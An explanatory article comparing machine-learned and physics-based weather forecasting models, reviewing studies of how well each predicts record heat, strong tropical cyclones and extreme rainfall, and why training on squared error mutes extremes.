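A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts from an estimate of the pressure, temperature, wind and humidity in each. It uses the laws of fluid motion to calculate how these values change over a short time, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast. Some processes, such as the air currents inside a thunderstorm, are too small for the boxes, so the model represents them with approximate formulas, and the forecast depends on these as well as on physical laws.

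Researchers usually compare learned models with the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF produces a single high-resolution forecast, called HRES, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so the spread of the ensemble shows how uncertain the forecast is.

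A learned model replaces the equations with a trained network. FourCastNet, an early model from Nvidia, calculates

$$x(t+\Delta t)=M(x(t),\theta),$$

where $x(t)$ is the state of the atmosphere (20 variables at about a million grid points), $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $\Delta t$ is six hours. The network takes its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

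Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones* that learned models, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than leading physics-based ones. Training one copy of FourCastNet took them about seven days on four graphics processors. That training is amortised over many fast forecasts, so large ensembles take little compute.

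Learned models are also more accurate by most average measures. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed studies, cites two results from Google DeepMind. GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures, and GenCast, which produces an ensemble, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

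Learned models still need physics-based ones. Most of them learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model to fill in the places and times that nobody measured. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that learned models also usually get their starting conditions from a physics-based system, and that some forecasts for several weeks ahead use physics-based forecasts as inputs. It therefore concludes that if physics-based modelling got worse, learned models would get worse too. The computation needed to run a learned model does not include this supporting work. Developers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, which would remove part of the dependence.

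### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Sun and colleagues tested whether a learned model could forecast very strong tropical cyclones after seeing only weaker ones. Cyclones range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger ones have lower air pressure at the centre. The researchers trained FourCastNet on several versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

- all the data
- the data without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly removes all Category 3 to 5 cyclones
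- a set of the same size as that one, but with the strong cyclones kept and other moments removed at random
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only

They trained five copies on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.

The copies trained without strong cyclones failed. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, they predicted it would strengthen for about a day, but the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with the storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted it would weaken. The copies trained on the random selection did about as well as those trained on everything, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

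Standard tests would not have revealed this problem. All three groups of copies were about equally accurate on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, and even the copies that had never seen a strong cyclone predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms well. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The copies trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better in that ocean than the copies trained without any strong cyclones. They predicted that every test storm there would strengthen, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they matched the copies trained on all the data.

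Examples of low pressure alone were not enough for the network, which needed examples of similar storms. All the training sets kept storms from outside the tropics, which often have central pressures below 988 hPa. But these storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat released by condensing water, so the same low pressure goes with different winds.

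The experiment is strong evidence because the researchers controlled the model's training data, but it covers one fairly old model and one kind of storm. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a model that generates rainstorms. The researchers removed the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data, and the model still produced storms in the excluded range. But it received each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, so this doesn't show that it would have forecast one unprompted.

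### Rainfall in Dubai

During a storm in the United Arab Emirates in April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In the ERA5 reanalysis, the average over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm.

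*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how three learned models forecast the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, both predicted more than 50 mm. GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. The third model, FuXi, got the timing and location right but predicted less than 33 mm.

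One possible explanation is extrapolation, in which a model learns from weaker storms near Dubai what a stronger one would do. The other is translocation, in which it learns from storms of similar strength in other regions. The training data contained many such storms at similar latitudes. Southerly winds and humidity this high had occurred around Dubai before, but together they carried north an amount of moisture that was new to the area, though not to the Northern Hemisphere.

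The evidence favours translocation, which would also explain why FourCastNet could forecast strong cyclones in an ocean where its training data contained none. The evidence for Dubai is less direct, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have cost too much. The researchers instead trained existing models further on modified data and traced which parts of the input affected the forecast for Dubai. They found no evidence of extrapolation. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so the case doesn't show that learned models are better at such events.

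### Record heat, cold and wind

Individual storms may be unrepresentative, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts of thousands of local records. For every grid cell on land outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. A later value counted as a record if it went beyond the matching extreme. Twice-daily data for 2020 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

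These numbers are less impressive than they look, because one heatwave can set records in hundreds of neighbouring cells. Only about one in 1,100 of the temperatures checked was a heat record, so a model could do badly on every heat record with little effect on its average score.

Zhang and colleagues compared the physics-based model HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Most of the learned models were more accurate over the whole year, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). The results for 2018 were similar. The learned models also predicted too few records, and the further a heat record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it. The researchers suggest that the learned models' forecasts have a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in the training data, whereas physical laws have no such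 limit.

Testing only on record-breaking weather that occurred can reward a model that exaggerates, so the researchers also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had predicted a record. HRES was still more accurate.

### Why squared error mutes extremes

The main reply concerns how developers trained these models. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast, and developers usually train such models to minimise squared error or something close to it. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature will be either 30 °C or 40 °C, with equal probability, and that the local record is 38 °C. The expected squared error of a forecast $c$ is

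$$\tfrac12(30-c)^2+\tfrac12(40-c)^2=(c-35)^2+25,$$

which is smallest at $c=35$. The best forecast by this measure is a temperature that will not occur, and it never predicts a record although the chance of one is 50%. Whenever the temperature reaches 40 °C, the forecast is 5 degrees too low.

Squared error also makes rain forecasts too smooth. Suppose 30 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecaster who picks the wrong town gets a total squared error of $30^2+30^2=1{,}800$, once for the missing rain and once for the false alarm. Predicting 15 mm in both towns gives 450, although neither town will get 15 mm.

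Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that when a model underestimates larger records by more, this is weak evidence that it has an upper limit. If an ideal average forecast is 35 °C, it is 5 degrees too low on a day that reaches 40 °C and 7 degrees too low on a day that reaches 42 °C. Choosing more extreme days makes the forecast look worse even if the model has learned everything it could.

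But this does not fully explain why HRES did better. Imagine a single run of a physics-based model that is just as well informed, so that it predicts 30 °C or 40 °C with equal probability whatever the actual temperature turns out to be. On days that reach 40 °C, the run correctly predicts a record half the time, while the average forecast never does. But the run is 10 degrees too low on the other half, so on average it is also 5 degrees too low. Its root mean squared error is 7.1 degrees, compared with 5 for the average forecast. In general, if the run's prediction $X$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then for any actual temperature $y$

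$$\mathbb{E}[(X-y)^2]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2.$$

Training on squared error can therefore explain why the learned models predicted too few records, but it can't alone explain why HRES had smaller errors and less bias on the records that occurred. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as more information about these events, a tendency towards more extreme values, or an error measure that favoured it. The learned models may also have failed to extrapolate.

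Later data suggest that HRES does differ from an ordinary ensemble run. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of the heat records of 2022. A randomly chosen ensemble run would be warmer than that average only about half the time. HRES's finer grid may be part of the reason.

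### Comparing probabilities

Wessel and colleagues argue that a fair test should compare forecasts of the same kind. An ensemble model can put half its forecasts at 30 °C and half at 40 °C instead of predicting the average, 35 °C. If only the 40 °C forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble gives a 50% chance of a new one. Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same historical data.

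Researchers often score such forecasts with the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if one occurs and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. In the example, predicting 50% always scores 0.25, while predicting a record with certainty averages 0.5, because it scores 0 on half the days and 1 on the rest. Because the average includes days without records, exaggerating the probability of a record does not improve a model's average score.

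Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's ensemble with two learned ones from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast), over land in 2022. They also tested ECMWF's ensemble after a simple statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They counted a temperature as a heat record if it was above the highest in ERA5 for that place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017. The table shows the share of heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, for lead times of up to five days. The other columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

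| Ensemble | Records above every forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records observed for each one expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| ECMWF physics, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The physics ensemble missed far more records than the learned models did. The correction removed nearly all of this difference, so the uncorrected forecasts contained useful information but were often too cool or too narrowly spread. However, the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and the learned models still had better Brier scores.

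The results do not necessarily show that WeatherNext 2 can extrapolate. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version that produced an archive of its 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. If Wessel and colleagues used the same version, some of their records may have been no hotter than temperatures from 2018 to 2021 in the model's training data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by defining records with data up to 2021. They tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using a coarser grid. They measured how far each value exceeded the old record, scaled by the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly extreme. Their main score covers both the probability and the size of a record.

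In forecasts made two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's on heat records, and 55% to 62% better on heat more than two units beyond the old record. Ten days ahead, they scored 2% to 10% better on heat records and 26% to 46% better on heat more than two units beyond the old record.

Much of the improvement came from raising fewer false alarms, which is useful but different from predicting an unprecedented heatwave. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred. When records did occur, its forecasts were about 3% worse than ECMWF's by a related score. Only 28 cases went more than two units beyond the old record, and ECMWF's ensemble predicted about eight times too many of these.

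Wessel and colleagues, by contrast, found that ECMWF's ensemble predicted too few records. The studies suggest different reasons for the learned models' advantage, but they do not contradict each other, because they use different grids, thresholds and estimates of the actual weather.

### Disagreement about what happened

Forecast scores can depend on which estimate of the actual weather researchers use. A thermometer measures the temperature at one point, not across a whole grid cell, so researchers usually compare forecasts with ERA5 or with the HRES analysis, the state from which HRES starts its forecasts. ERA5 has a resolution of about 31 km and the HRES analysis about 9 km. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

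Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of comparing HRES with its own analysis and most of the learned models with ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, comparing every model with the same estimate of the actual weather. For heat and cold records in ERA5, two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when every model was measured against the HRES analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either estimate.

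The newer ensembles' advantage also depends on the dataset used to check their forecasts. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when Wessel and colleagues checked them against the HRES analysis, which developers had used to train both models further. Against ERA5, they lost much of this advantage and did worse on some measures. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern for 2020.

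Measurements from weather stations provide a more independent check, although both ERA5 and the HRES analysis also use them. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. This supports the claim that the learned models were better overall. But 50% to 52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast from the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble, probably partly because a forecast for a whole grid cell smooths out local peaks. Someone relying on either kind of model for warnings in a particular town would still miss many records.

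### Where the dispute stands

Several learned ensembles have forecast temperatures beyond local records better than a leading physics ensemble, though the size of the advantage depends on the score and the estimate of the actual weather. These results make it hard to defend the claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond such records. Both studies of ensembles are recent preprints that cover one year. Messori and colleagues, who left preprints out of their formal review, concluded that physics-based models still forecast records better. They note that almost all the published tests of records used single forecasts from models trained on squared error.

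The evidence on wind is more mixed. One of Van Velthoven and colleagues' four ensembles beat ECMWF's on wind records at every lead time and margin. Two others lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer lead times. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse than ECMWF's even two days ahead.

Messori and colleagues find that learned models are consistently good at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones but weaker on intensity. Before Hurricane Helene in 2024, three learned models predicted the path about as well as an American physics-based model, but unlike that model, they underestimated the storm's strength. Wessel and colleagues' results cover only temperature, so they can't show how well learned models predict cyclone intensity. Temperature varies smoothly over large areas, while a cyclone's strongest winds occupy a small area and the most violent storms are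 rare.

Learned and physics-based models also make different mistakes when an event is unusual. In December 2022, a cold front brought record temperature drops to the plains of the United States. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models did not reproduce the sudden drop in temperature. Messori and colleagues cite a suggestion that the learned models had picked up the typical speed of such fronts from past data. If so, relying on typical cases may have improved their timing but worsened their forecast of the temperature drop.

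Combining learned and physics-based models often works better than using either alone. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, researchers ran a detailed regional physics model and took the surrounding weather from a learned model's forecast. This gave useful predictions, up to 8.5 days ahead, of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall. When the surrounding weather came from a global physics-based model instead, the predictions were useful only up to 3 days ahead. Messori and colleagues report similar improvements for many kinds of extreme weather, especially when a learned model corrects the output of a physics-based one.

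The better choice also depends on what people do with a forecast. In one comparison that Messori and colleagues cite, the physics-based HRES caught more extremes, so it was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage it prevents. AIFS, a learned model, raised fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection is expensive.

### Climates that nobody has observed

Skill at forecasting record heat doesn't show that a model can predict the climate. A weather forecast starts from today's atmosphere, which already reflects the warming so far, so the model only has to calculate changes over the next few days. For a climate projection, the model has to calculate how the atmosphere will respond over decades to levels of greenhouse gases that have no equivalent in the training data.

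Examples from other regions may help with part of this problem, because a future summer in a cool region might resemble present summers somewhere warmer, much as the Dubai storm resembled storms elsewhere. But there are no examples from other regions of what happens when the hottest places become hotter still, or when the concentration of carbon dioxide rises everywhere at once. Rising greenhouse gases also act on the climate from outside, so predicting their effect means predicting the result of an intervention, and data on past weather alone may not be enough for that.

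*Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested learned models on a 2017 storm in California, with starting conditions altered to represent a past or a future climate. The researchers compared the results with those of a physics-based model, because nobody can observe that storm in another climate. Two of the learned models lost almost all the effect of the changed climate within 24 hours. Sun and colleagues cite another study in which learned models made fairly reliable short forecasts under climate change. The failure may therefore not apply to every model, but neither study tested forecasts spanning decades.

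Fast learned models could simulate thousands of years of weather to estimate how often very rare storms occur. Sun and colleagues warn that these estimates may be unreliable if the model cannot produce storms stronger than those in its training data, as happened in their cyclone experiment. A long simulation would then contain too few of the rarest storms.

Physics-based models can also have this problem, because their approximate formulas for clouds and storms may be less accurate in a warmer world. But the basic laws of motion and energy they use do not change with the climate. Developers can also train learned models on physics-based simulations of warmer climates, which would provide examples that the historical record lacks. However, any error in how the simulations respond to warming could carry over to the learned models.
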